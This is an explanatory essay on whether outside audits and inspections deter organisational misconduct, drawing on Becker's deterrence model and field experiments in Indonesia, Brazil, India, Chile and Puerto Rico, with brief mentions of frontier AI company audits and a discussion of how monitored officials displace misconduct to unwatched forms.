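# Does third-party monitoring of powerful organisations reduce misconduct, or only some kinds of it?

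## What monitoring is, and how its effect on misconduct is measured

In third-party monitoring, someone outside an organisation observes its conduct and reports on it to others. The monitor may be a state auditor who checks a village's building accounts, an accounting firm that audits a company's books, a mission that observes an election, a group of patients who monitor a clinic, or a specialist who tests an AI company's model before release. The case for monitoring is that officials and managers know far more about their own conduct than the people who depend on them, and sometimes have reasons to hide it.

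Misconduct here means conduct by an organisation or its officers that breaks a law, a binding standard or a public commitment, or that conceals such a breach. Examples include theft from a road budget, emissions above a legal limit, and a company's failure to run safety tests it publicly promised. Harmful or foolish conduct that breaks no rule does not count. This restriction matters because a monitor needs a standard to judge conduct against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, treats a meaningful set of standards, with strong incentives to comply, as critical to the scheme.

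Three other arrangements are related to monitoring. In internal control, an organisation checks itself. Its own staff see the most, but they answer to people with a stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Voluntary disclosure is whatever an organisation chooses to publish about itself, without an outsider checking it. In regulation, a public authority makes rules and punishes those who break them. Monitoring provides facts on which a regulator can act, and one body often does both jobs. For example, a pollution board may monitor a factory by sending inspectors and regulate it by ordering it to shut.

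It is not always clear whether an assessment counts as third-party monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier research into audit practice, describes "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to veto the publication of bad results. An assessor paid by the company is still a third party, but has little auditor independence (the degree to which an auditor's income, appointment and future work do not depend on the organisation audited). If the company can also suppress the findings, the assessor counts as a third party only when those findings become public.

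Outside assessment also covers two different activities. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim or commitment is true, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Misconduct comes to light mainly through verification, since an evaluator may find that a product is dangerous without finding that anyone has broken a rule.

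### Detection, deterrence and the chain between them

Detection is a monitor's discovery of misconduct that has taken place. Deterrence is the prevention of misconduct by making those tempted expect to be caught and punished. Either can occur without the other. An auditor who uncovers the same fraud in the same office every year is detecting it without deterring it. An auditor whom everyone fears may find nothing because there is no misconduct to find, but an outsider cannot tell that clean report from one by an auditor who missed everything.

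For monitoring to deter an act, the person tempted has to expect four steps to follow it: someone examines the act (probability *a*), recognises it as a breach (*d*) and reports it truthfully (*r*), and someone with the power to punish does so (*s*), imposing a loss of *F* on the wrongdoer. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so *d* is the chance that an examiner recognises a breach after examining it. The chance that a breach ends in punishment is therefore the product of the four probabilities.

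The reasoning descends from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other use. He wrote that expected utility as *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms and U the person's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to a comparison between the gain and the average penalty. Splitting Becker's single *p* into the four steps, a person forgoes a gain *G* when

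*a* × *d* × *r* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose the gain from a breach is 10, the penalty is 50, auditors report truthfully nine times in ten, and half of reported breaches are punished.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *r* | *s* | Expected penalty | Does it exceed a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breach, certain audit | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18 | Yes |
| Visible breach, 4% chance of audit | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.72 | No |
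| Breach that auditors seldom recognise, certain audit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.25 | No |

The numbers are invented, except for the 4%, which was the usual chance of an audit in the Indonesian village road projects that Olken (2007) studied in *Monitoring Corruption*.

The two failures in the table need different remedies. More auditing can deter the visible breach, because the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of an audit passes about 56%. The breach that auditors seldom recognise is already audited every time, so deterring it requires either that auditors recognise it at least about 45% of the time or that the penalty rise from 50 to more than 222. If auditors report truthfully less than half the time, even a guaranteed audit no longer deters the visible breach.

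This is one reason why doubling inspections may not greatly reduce misconduct. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They hypothesised that the extra visits, which they had assigned at random, were poorly targeted. The model suggests that the effect would be small in any case, because doubling *a* doubles the expected penalty, which changes the decision only of those whose gain lies between the old penalty and the new one.

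The formula leaves out, among other things, the damage that a published report does to a wrongdoer's reputation, whether or not anyone is punished. If *R* is the loss from publication alone, the expected cost becomes *a* × *d* × *r* × (*s* × *F* + *R*). With *R* at 20, the expected cost of a visible breach that is certain to be audited rises from 18 to 32.4, and some of that cost remains even where courts do nothing. The expected cost of a breach that auditors seldom recognise is still only 4.05, because reputational damage, like a fine, depends on someone noticing the breach.

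The formula also leaves out norms. Many people would not steal from a road fund however small the chance of being caught, so the formula overpredicts misconduct where monitoring is weak. Becker's full account of the number of offences does allow for this, through a "portmanteau variable" that covers law-abidingness as well as the income available from legal work and from other offences.

People act on the chance of punishment they perceive, which may be badly wrong. A new audit programme can frighten officials more in its first year than in its fifth, after they have learned how little misconduct the auditors recognise. For people who are neutral about risk, a 10% rise in the chance of punishment has the same effect as a 10% rise in its severity. Becker showed that the chance matters more for people who like risk and the severity more for people who dislike it. He noted that people with judicial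 experience commonly thought the chance mattered more.

### Why recorded violations mislead

Misconduct is hard to count because the people responsible hide it. An agency can count only recorded violations, which equal the true number of breaches multiplied by the share that monitors examine, recognise and report. Closer monitoring reduces the number of breaches but raises the share recorded. Suppose an industry commits 100 breaches a year and inspectors record a tenth of them, or 10 violations. If stricter inspection deters 40 breaches and raises the recorded share to four-tenths, inspectors will record 24 violations. The official figure will have more than doubled even though misconduct has fallen by two-fifths. An agency that dismisses half its inspectors can expect recorded violations to fall while misconduct rises.

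In workplace safety, for example, American employers must keep a log of injuries. Inspectors often find the log incomplete and order the firm to keep it properly, after which recorded injuries rise. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, describes a large increase of this kind. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few big factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at the largest manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The increase almost certainly came from fuller reporting rather than more dangerous factories.

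Asking people how much misconduct they perceive is not a reliable substitute for measuring it directly. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, reports that villagers' perceptions suggested more corruption in ethnically diverse communities, but data on missing money did not support this.

Simply comparing inspected organisations with the rest is also misleading. As Levine explained, inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have worse records than others for reasons unrelated to inspection. The bias can also favour inspection. Injury rates usually fall back after a sudden spike, so an inspection prompted by the spike may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway. Selection can make voluntary schemes look effective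 too. The federal programme for model employers admits and keeps only firms with injury rates below their industry's average, so its members' good records are no evidence that the programme improves safety.

### How researchers get round the problem

If inspections are assigned at random, the inspected and uninspected groups should differ on average only in the inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind the testimony and with the same title, used inspections that California's safety agency had for years assigned at random to some workplaces in dangerous industries. It compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others and measured injuries using workers' compensation claims. An inspection gives a firm no new reason to record these claims more fully. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the comparison firms, and Levine told the committee there was evidence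 that the decline lasted at least five years.

Levine called this a "gold standard" trial, which is a little generous. A U.S. Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not know the full pool from which the agency had drawn its names, and had to build the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Some comparison firms may even have been on the agency's list without being visited. An injury is not necessarily a breach of the rules, so the result shows that workplaces became safer, and better compliance is only the likely explanation. Levine also pointed out that the comparison captures what happens to a firm after a visit, but not how the threat of a visit affects every other firm in the state. Most deterrence would come from that threat, so the trial leaves most of it unmeasured.

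Researchers can check an organisation's records against an independent physical measure. In the Indonesian experiment, Olken had engineers dig core samples from finished village roads, estimate how much sand, rock and gravel had been used, price the materials from local surveys, and compare the total with the village's reported spending. Some material always blows off a truck or sinks into the ground, so the team also built four 60-metre test roads with carefully measured materials to estimate how much is lost without theft. Villagers did not know about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, and the survey finished before the final round of audits began, so it mostly measured the effect of expecting an audit. Olken warned that the estimated level of theft depends on the assumed losses. Differences between groups of villages are more reliable because the same losses apply to each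 group.

A back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether an auditor's report was true. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used back-checks on private environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Staff of engineering colleges visited a random fifth of the sites where auditors in a reformed scheme had taken readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The researchers ran similar checks on plants outside the scheme without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits there falsely put a reading below the legal limit. That share is of all audits compared, including those of plants that did comply, so the rate of false reports among plants over the limit must have been higher.

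A back-check alone does not show which link in the chain failed. Audits in Gujarat often sold for less than the cost of taking the samples, so Duflo and colleagues suspected that auditors had skipped some measurements. If so, some of what looks like untruthful reporting (*r*) was an examination that never happened (*a*). An honest report also does not prove that the air is cleaner, so they separately surveyed actual pollution about six months after the last audit visits.

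### Questions that sort kinds of misconduct

All three methods need something to measure, such as gravel, smoke or insurance claims. The best evidence on monitoring therefore comes from kinds of misconduct that are comparatively easy to monitor, and a good result there may not apply to misconduct arranged in a private conversation between two executives. Five questions help to judge how widely a result applies.

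- Does the misconduct leave a trace? Gravel that never went into a road is still missing a year later. Emissions vary by the day, and plants in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance, so a manager could run the filters for the visit. A spoken instruction to ignore a test result may leave nothing at all.
- Is the standard clear? An inspector can compare a reading with a numerical limit. Where the rule asks for "adequate" precautions, the inspector may see everything and still have no breach to report, or may report one that lawyers then argue away. Vagueness lowers both *d* and *s*.
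- Is it within scope, meaning the activities, sites, records and period that the monitor may examine? For anything outside, *a* is zero, however competent the monitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the AI company Anthropic had committed itself to roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can establish that the company carried out a risk assessment, but not whether its safeguards worked.
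- Can it be moved? If a wrongdoer can get much the same gain in a form, place or period that nobody examines, a fall in the monitored breach overstates the improvement. This is displacement, and a researcher who measures only the monitored breach will miss it.
- Who besides the wrongdoer knows of it? A labourer whom the village underpays knows it that evening and has every reason to complain. A villager walking along a finished road has no idea how deep the gravel goes. When the only people who know are those who profit, a monitor has to find the breach unaided.

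## When the prospect of an audit reduces misconduct

Most of these questions have favourable answers for the Indonesian village roads. Missing gravel can be detected by comparing the road with the village's own accounts. Olken could therefore vary the chance of an audit and measure how much money went missing.

### The village roads

A national programme, financed by a World Bank loan, paid for small works in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the labour. Theft usually took one of two forms. A supplier could write a receipt for more rock than he had delivered and share the extra money with officials. Or the team could persuade villagers to work unpaid, which is customary on public works in Java, and bill the project for their wages.

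Olken studied 608 villages. After the programme had awarded the money but before anyone had bought materials, his staff told 283 of them that the state audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other 325 faced the usual 4% chance of an audit. He assigned the audits by subdistrict because officials talk to their neighbours and might have expected an audit if a nearby village had one. The agency confirmed this in a letter, audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, and audited all the chosen villages at the end. The auditors presented their findings at an open meeting in each village.

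The engineers used core samples to work out the quantities of material. Labourers reported wages in interviews, and suppliers and builders from outside the village provided prices. In villages that expected only the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected they were certain to be audited.

That fall of 8.5 percentage points, a little under a third, is just short of statistical significance by the conventional test. When Olken compared only subdistricts in the same district and at the same stage of the programme, the fall shrank to 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. But when he included culverts, retaining walls and other small works alongside the road, it was about nine points however he estimated it. He settled on eight points as a fair summary.

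He also considered whether something other than honesty had improved. If the audits had led villages to appoint better builders, cheap aspects of quality, such as the shape of the rocks and the compactness of the surface, should have improved too, but they did not. If villages had only kept their books more carefully, the change should have been in the spending they reported. Instead it was in their actual spending, although that comparison is not statistically significant. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages that had only been warned of an audit. The reduction therefore seems to have come from deterrence, not from anything the auditors corrected on their visits.

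Materials and wages each improved by about eight points, but neither result is significant alone. Prices did not improve, because even in villages without the extra audits, the prices in the accounts almost matched those in the survey. All the missing money came from overstated quantities. It is much harder to find out how many truckloads of sand arrived than what a truckload costs.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when villages were certain to be audited. Some of that may be ordinary wastage that the test roads failed to capture. Another reason, judging by the audit reports, seems to be that auditors could recognise the disorder that accompanies theft but could not prove the theft. They recorded at least one fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had not followed the tendering rules,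 and 17% lacked receipts. Very few reports, if any, contained enough evidence to prosecute anyone. The auditors were not wholly careless or corrupt, because the villages they marked down for poor administration also had more money missing by the engineers' measure.

Officials' relatives got more of the jobs when a project was audited. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. Relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, given that only 30% of all households had such work. This looks like displacement, with family jobs replacing some of the stolen cash, but a project head who fears an audit may also want workers he can trust. Olken tested the second explanation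 by looking at villagers with many social ties, who ought to be reliable for similar reasons, and found that the audits did not clearly raise their chances of a job. Officials' relatives also tended to get the better-paid skilled work. Olken leaned towards nepotism as the explanation but did not claim to have settled the matter.

### Invitations and comment forms

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. The project team received its money in instalments and had to account for each one at a village meeting before receiving the next. The meetings were open to everyone in theory, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head, who normally writes the invitations, can fill the room with his supporters. In about two-thirds of the villages, Olken's team distributed either 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting. In half of those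 villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers could return the form to a sealed box, and one of Olken's staff read a summary of the comments aloud at the meeting.

Attendance rose by about 40%, and nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers. People returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. Those at the meetings became a little bolder. They discussed corruption more often, and villages with comment forms were more likely to take serious action, such as demanding the money back. But such action remained rare, and the total amount missing hardly changed. The table shows the percentage of reported spending that was missing without and with each measure. The starting figures differ because Olken compared audited villages with unaudited ones, and compared villages that received invitations or forms with villages that received neither.

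| Measure | Main road items | Materials | Unskilled wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7 → 19.2 | 24.0 → 16.2 | 31.2 → 23.1 |
| Invitations | 25.2 → 23.0 | 20.9 → 22.1 | 36.9 → 18.0 |
| Invitations with comment forms | 25.2 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.0 | 36.9 → 26.7 |

Invitations alone roughly halved the share of wages that went missing, but they had no effect on missing spending on materials, which made up about two-thirds of the cost of a road. Olken attributes the difference to what labourers stood to gain. A labourer who discovers that the team has billed for his unpaid work can demand the wages, but a villager who exposes a thin layer of gravel gets only a small share of the benefit of a better road.

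Olken found little sign that labourers simply knew more about wages than about gravel. Villagers' suspicions of corruption were almost unrelated to the wages missing in their village. The invitations also protected wages less where more of the labourers came from other villages and so could not attend. This is weak evidence, because the villages chose where to hire. Still, it seems that people who know about a breach also need a reason to act on it.

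The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took the forms home, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The forms the heads distributed came back more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given them to people who were likely to be positive.

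### What one building season can show

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, so it paid for itself even without counting the value of a better road. Olken thought that giving each project a 25% or 50% chance of being audited might achieve most of the gain at much lower cost than auditing every project, but he had compared only a 4% chance with a 100% chance.

Olken's data also cover only one project per village, over about a year. The effect could shrink over time if officials who meet auditors regularly start bribing them, or grow if routine audits discourage people who want to steal from volunteering for the project team. Olken raised both possibilities and suggested rotating auditors to guard against bribery. He could not observe whether villagers later voted out officials whom the auditors had criticised.

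### One threat and three kinds of misconduct

The Indonesian audits threatened to expose one kind of theft, while an experiment in Brazil tested how the threat of an audit affected three quite different kinds of rule-breaking in the same towns. In 2003 the federal audit office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending teams to check how they had spent their federal grants. In May 2009 it drew 120 municipalities and told their mayors by letter that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Each therefore had a 25% chance of being audited, compared with about 5% for the country's other 5,400 or so municipalities.

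Zamboni and Litschig (2018) designed the experiment with the CGU, and *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* compares what auditors found in the two groups. In procurement, the higher audit risk reduced the share of audited money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points, from about 18%, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15 points, from about 32%. The share of money overstates what was stolen, because when auditors found a sham tender in an inspection, the researchers usually had to count the whole sum inspected. Most of the improvement came from purchases in which officials could restrict who was allowed to bid. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not clearly change.

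In health care, the auditors surveyed households. About half of those in the ordinary-risk municipalities said community health workers visited less often than the required once a month, and more than one in five said a doctor had not seen them when they needed one. Zamboni and Litschig found no sign that the higher audit risk improved either. In the cash-transfer programme Bolsa Família, the auditors visited recipients at home to check their income and number of children. They found few irregularities in either group of municipalities, and the higher risk again made no clear difference.

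Zamboni and Litschig's explanation is that auditors can often prove a breach of procurement law, which requires officials to document every step of a purchase, and that the penalties include fines and prison. A nurse who stays at home risks only her job. She can also dispute a neighbour's complaint that the clinic was shut, and the auditor, who was not there, cannot tell who is right. Cheating on cash benefits is risky even without auditors, because everyone in a small town can see how many children a family has. Zamboni and Litschig point to a similar result from Ghana, where health facility staff were already following the rules, and Dizon-Ross, Dupas and Robinson found that the threat of an audit did not change how the facilities distributed bed nets.

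These results fit the chain of probabilities described earlier very well, but the three activities differ in at least three ways (size of penalty, ease of proof and visibility to neighbours), so the experiment cannot show which difference matters most. The CGU's letters went only to mayors, and health workers may not have heard about the higher risk of an audit. The health results are also imprecise. For the monthly visits, the data are compatible with an improvement or a deterioration of as much as 21 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that audits deterred corrupt purchasing, but only weak evidence that they failed to deter absence.

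Another difficulty is that the CGU's own auditors measured the outcome, whereas Olken used independent engineers. A Brazilian official who hid his fraud better would therefore have looked as if he had reformed. To address this, Zamboni and Litschig looked only at breaches that are hard to hide, such as choosing a more restricted form of tender than the law allows, and found that these fell too. They could not rule out that officials stole more from funds outside the CGU's scope, or waited until the year of higher audit risk had passed.

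### What has to follow a finding

The Brazilian officials who changed their behaviour were those with most to lose. In Java, prosecutions of village officials were rare, so the main risks they faced were embarrassment, having to return the money in public, and losing the next election. In the version of his study circulated in 2005, Olken found that audits reduced missing spending by 31 percentage points in villages where the head faced an election within two years, nearly four times the average effect. The reduction was greatest where the head had won narrowly last time. More distant elections made no such difference. The result deserves some caution, because Olken did not control the election dates and the published article mentions it only in passing. But it is what one would expect if audit findings matter mostly because of how voters respond to them.

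The regular Brazilian lotteries, which sometimes drew the same municipality twice, give better evidence on what happens after an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that the CGU had audited before with those it was auditing for the first time, in audit rounds from 2006 to 2013. Municipalities fell into one group or the other by chance, and both groups faced the same risk of an audit. The auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities with a previous audit, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork and badly stored food or medical equipment.

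Eight per cent is small compared with the fall in corrupt purchasing in the 2009 experiment, but the two figures measure different effects. First-time municipalities had also been subject to the lottery, so the comparison leaves out any deterrent effect it had on the whole country. The 8 per cent measures the additional effect of having been audited. Avis and colleagues valued this effect at about R$355,000 a year for an average municipality, assuming that the sums stolen fall in line with the number of corrupt acts.

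After an audit, a municipality was about 20% more likely to have a police operation against corruption or a mayor's conviction. This was roughly 30 additional cases on a base of 140, mostly in municipalities with their own court district. The CGU sends its reports to the police and prosecutors, who use them to choose targets and build cases.

To find out whether mayors feared the courts or the voters, Avis and colleagues looked at mayors who were audited early in their term and again before the next election. Corruption was still 12.7% lower. Second-term mayors, who could not stand again, did not respond clearly less than first-term mayors. The researchers then fitted a model of a mayor's choices to the data and attributed 72% of the reduction to the fear of legal penalties. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the simpler comparisons allow for a larger effect from voters.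 They suggest that electing better mayors reduced corruption by only about 2%, but they are also consistent with a reduction of 15%.

Avis and colleagues recount Ferraz and Finan's 2008 finding that when an audit came before an election, voters punished bad mayors and rewarded good ones. The emphasis on courts in Brazil and on elections in Java probably reflects who could punish misconduct in each place. If a country's prosecutors ignore audit reports, audits are unlikely to have the effect they had in Brazil unless voters read the reports.

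Publicity also helped audits deter corruption in places the auditors had not visited. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional neighbour that the CGU had audited reduced corruption by 7.5%. The reduction was 10.4% in those with local television, and Avis and colleagues found no effect where there were no local media. Towns with a radio station differ from towns without one, but the pattern held when the researchers allowed for income, education and the urban share of the population.

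Audit findings also depend on what is classified as corruption. In one Indonesian village, the head of the project team claimed about $200 in expenses without receipts. Olken classified this as a procedural finding because a missing receipt doesn't prove corruption. In a Brazilian town, a mayor's representative withdrew R$1,200 and did not show how he had spent it, and the CGU classified this as moderate corruption. The CGU classified nearly three-quarters of the irregularities in an average audit as corrupt. Avis and colleagues contrast this with the mostly procedural findings in Java, but part of the difference must come from how the irregularities were classified.

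### Whether the gain lasts

Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a timetable that mayors can foresee, and publishes some reports shortly before an election and others after it. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose reports came out before the election. Zamboni and Litschig put the difference at about 67%. By the next round of audits, these municipalities were no less corrupt than the others.

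Mayors whose audit reports came out just before an election were re-elected more often. Bobonis and colleagues concluded that voters had selected politicians who were "responsive but corruptible", meaning that they behaved well when a report was due but were willing to steal at other times. A good pre-election report shows voters how a mayor acts when he is being monitored, but it is a poor guide to how he will act afterwards.

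In Brazil, by contrast, Avis and colleagues found no sign that the effect of an audit faded over time. One likely reason is that Brazilian mayors could never predict when they might be audited. The CGU held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget, and it announced how many municipalities it would draw in each state only shortly before the draw. Puerto Rican mayors could tell from the calendar when an audit was due. But the two places also differ in their courts and parties, so the comparison can't prove that unpredictability made the effect last in Brazil.

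Other gains from monitoring faded over time. Zamboni and Litschig describe a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city government began to monitor the prices they paid for basic supplies. Prices fell by about 15% at first, but nine months later the reduction was only about 10%. They also describe an Indian scheme in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses turned up for work. Absence fell at first, but eighteen months after the scheme began it had no effect, because the administrators who ran the health programme had undermined it.

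### Why more visits may add little

In an inspection experiment in Gujarat, the regulator doubled its visits to some plants, but compliance barely rose. This result complicates the argument that regulators should inspect more often if officials respond to the risk of an audit.

Part of the answer may be that doubling is a modest change. The Brazilian experiment multiplied the risk of an audit by five, and the Indonesian one, in Java, by twenty-five. But the larger increase did not produce the larger fall in misconduct. The share of money involved in corruption fell by more than half in Brazil, while missing spending fell by less than a third in Java. These measures are so different that the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits Olken's guess that the first increases in risk reduce misconduct the most. A manager who already expects inspectors learns less from an extra visit than a mayor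 who has never met an auditor learns from a first audit.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak response to where the extra visits went. Inspectors who can choose which plants to visit go to the ones they suspect. A lottery sends them just as often to plants that weren't considering a violation, where a visit has nothing to deter. But a lottery is also hard to predict and hard to avoid through bribery, which was much of its value in Brazil. In the inspections that Levine and colleagues studied, California's safety agency found a reasonable compromise. It chose workplaces at random, but only from dangerous industries, and injuries fell.

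Extra visits also achieve little where a finding usually leads to nothing more than a letter. Avis and colleagues used their model to simulate both remedies. A 10% increase in the legal costs of corruption reduced it by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduced it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. But these simulations describe a country where prosecutors were already using the audit reports.

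### When audits frighten honest officials

Auditors can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. A health official who knows that a faulty tender could cost her job may put off buying medicines, or buy fewer of them. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros raise this worry in the title of their 2016 study of the Brazilian lotteries, *Is Corruption Good for your Health?* According to Avis and colleagues, corruption in health spending fell by 5.4% in municipalities next to one that the CGU had audited. But an audit report may not distinguish between an official who has stopped cheating and one who has stopped buying, since neither commits procurement fraud.

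The reasoning behind the deterrence formula shows how this can happen. If auditors sometimes report honest purchases as breaches, honest purchases carry an expected penalty too. Suppose the expected penalty is 18 for a dishonest purchase, as in the earlier example, and 5 for an honest one because the rules are intricate and the auditors strict. Honesty then lowers an official's expected penalty by only 13, and the official can avoid the remaining 5 only by buying nothing. If stricter auditing raises both penalties by the same amount, the incentive to be honest doesn't change, but the incentive to buy nothing grows.

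*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found a related problem in Chile. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, and found that audits made public bodies less likely to buy through auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and existing suppliers, small firms and local firms won more of the contracts. The audit procedure seems to be the cause. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions, and procurement officers regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe. Officials who wanted a clean report therefore had good reason to avoid auctions.

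In the Brazilian experiment, audit pressure had the opposite effect. Municipalities at higher risk of an audit made fewer purchases with restricted bidding, and their purchases were larger on average. The CGU treats an unduly restricted tender as an irregularity, so officials had reason to open up the bidding. In both countries, officials seem to have chosen the procedures that auditors were least likely to criticise, so whether the public gained depended on what the auditors checked.

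Some evidence also suggests that the prospect of an audit does not broadly discourage spending. Zamboni and Litschig found that municipalities at higher risk of an audit received and spent about as much per head as the others in every main category, during the year of higher risk and after it. In Java, the audits appear to have increased villages' actual spending on roads. However, annual totals would not reveal delays or a shift from urgent purchases to ones that are easy to document.

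The effect of an audit also depends heavily on whether the authorities punish mistakes as if they were theft. In Brazil, Avis and colleagues found that police operations and convictions were more common where the CGU had recorded more corruption, but not where it had recorded more mismanagement, so honest but disorganised mayors had less to fear from the auditors than they may have thought.

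## How misconduct moves to what is not monitored

Officials who choose whatever procedure auditors criticise least may be giving up misconduct, or they may only be moving it to a form, place or time that nobody monitors. For example, an official might stop padding invoices and start selling building permits, a party might send its ballot-stuffers to a village without an observer, or a factory might run its filters only on inspection days.

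A true reduction in misconduct, displacement and better concealment can all look the same to a monitor. Suppose auditors used to find 20 false invoices a year in a town hall and now find eight. Officials may be writing fewer. They may be writing as many as before but forging them better, in which case the chance of recognition (*d*) has fallen and misconduct has not. Or they may have replaced the missing 12 with bribes for permits, which the auditors do not examine. A back-check of the invoices would expose the forgeries, but it could not distinguish a true reduction from a shift to bribes, because the number of false invoices has really fallen in both cases. To detect the shift, someone has to measure misconduct in the areas the auditors do not examine.

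### Why pressure on one form encourages another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. A school can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. If it pays teachers for test scores, they will put more effort into test practice. If that leaves them with less time and energy, they will put less into the rest of their teaching, and the pupils may end up worse off. This can happen even if the teachers are not lazy or cynical, because they only have to respond to pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

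The same reasoning applies to misconduct, with a penalty in place of the wage. Suppose an official can take money through false invoices (*x*₁), which auditors check, and through bribes for permits (*x*₂), which they do not. Each unit of either brings in 10. The effort and risk together are equivalent to losing (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2 + 0.5*x*₁*x*₂. The squared terms mean that each further unit takes more effort and risk than the last. The final term raises the effort and risk of each form as the official does more of the other, perhaps because both depend on the same few accomplices.

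The official increases each form until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ = 10 and *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₁ = 10.

Both forms therefore settle at 6.67, for a total of 13.33. When auditors begin to check invoices, they add an expected cost of 3 to each unit of *x*₁, so the right-hand side of the first equation falls from 10 to 7.

| | Invoices (watched) | Permits (unwatched) | Total |
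|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| After monitoring | 2.67 | 8.67 | 11.33 |

An auditor who counts only false invoices will report a fall of 4 units, or 60%. But half of that fall is misconduct that has moved to bribery. Bribes have risen by 2 units, so total misconduct has fallen by only 2 units, or 15%.

In this example, the displaced share equals the coefficient on *x*₁*x*₂. If it is zero, the two forms of misconduct are unrelated and none is displaced. As it approaches 1, they become near-perfect substitutes, and more bribery offsets almost all of the reduction in forged invoices. The coefficient can also be negative, for example when forged invoices help to hide the bribes. At −0.5, the same audit reduces invoices by 4 units and bribes by 2, so the auditor's figures understate the improvement.

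The share also depends on how easily the official can expand the unwatched form. If the cost of bribes rises twice as steeply (*x*₂² in place of *x*₂²/2), only a quarter of the gain is displaced. A harsher penalty does not change the share. As the penalty rises, false invoices fall and bribes rise in the same proportion, until the invoices disappear at a penalty of 5 per unit. Raising the penalty further has no effect.

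This assumes that a unit of either form of misconduct does the same harm. If a bribe for an unsafe building does twice the harm of a false invoice, the fall of 4 in false invoices and the rise of 2 in bribes leave total harm unchanged.

### From auctions to direct contracts

Public bodies in Chile made less use of auctions, a heavily checked procedure, when they were more likely to be audited. In 2011 and 2012 the national comptroller, which audits public bodies, chose where to send auditors partly by using a secret score of each body's importance. Bodies just above a cut-off were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it. Gerardino and colleagues found that the share of spending that went through auctions was about 7 to 9 points lower in the bodies just above the cut-off, while the share that went through direct contracts, in which officials pick the supplier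 themselves, was 6 to 8 points higher.

The effect on bodies that were audited must have been larger, because being just above the cut-off did not lead to an audit for most bodies. Simple scaling suggests a shift of 34 to 41 points towards direct contracts. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on that estimate, because the jump in audits at the cut-off was too weak statistically to support it.

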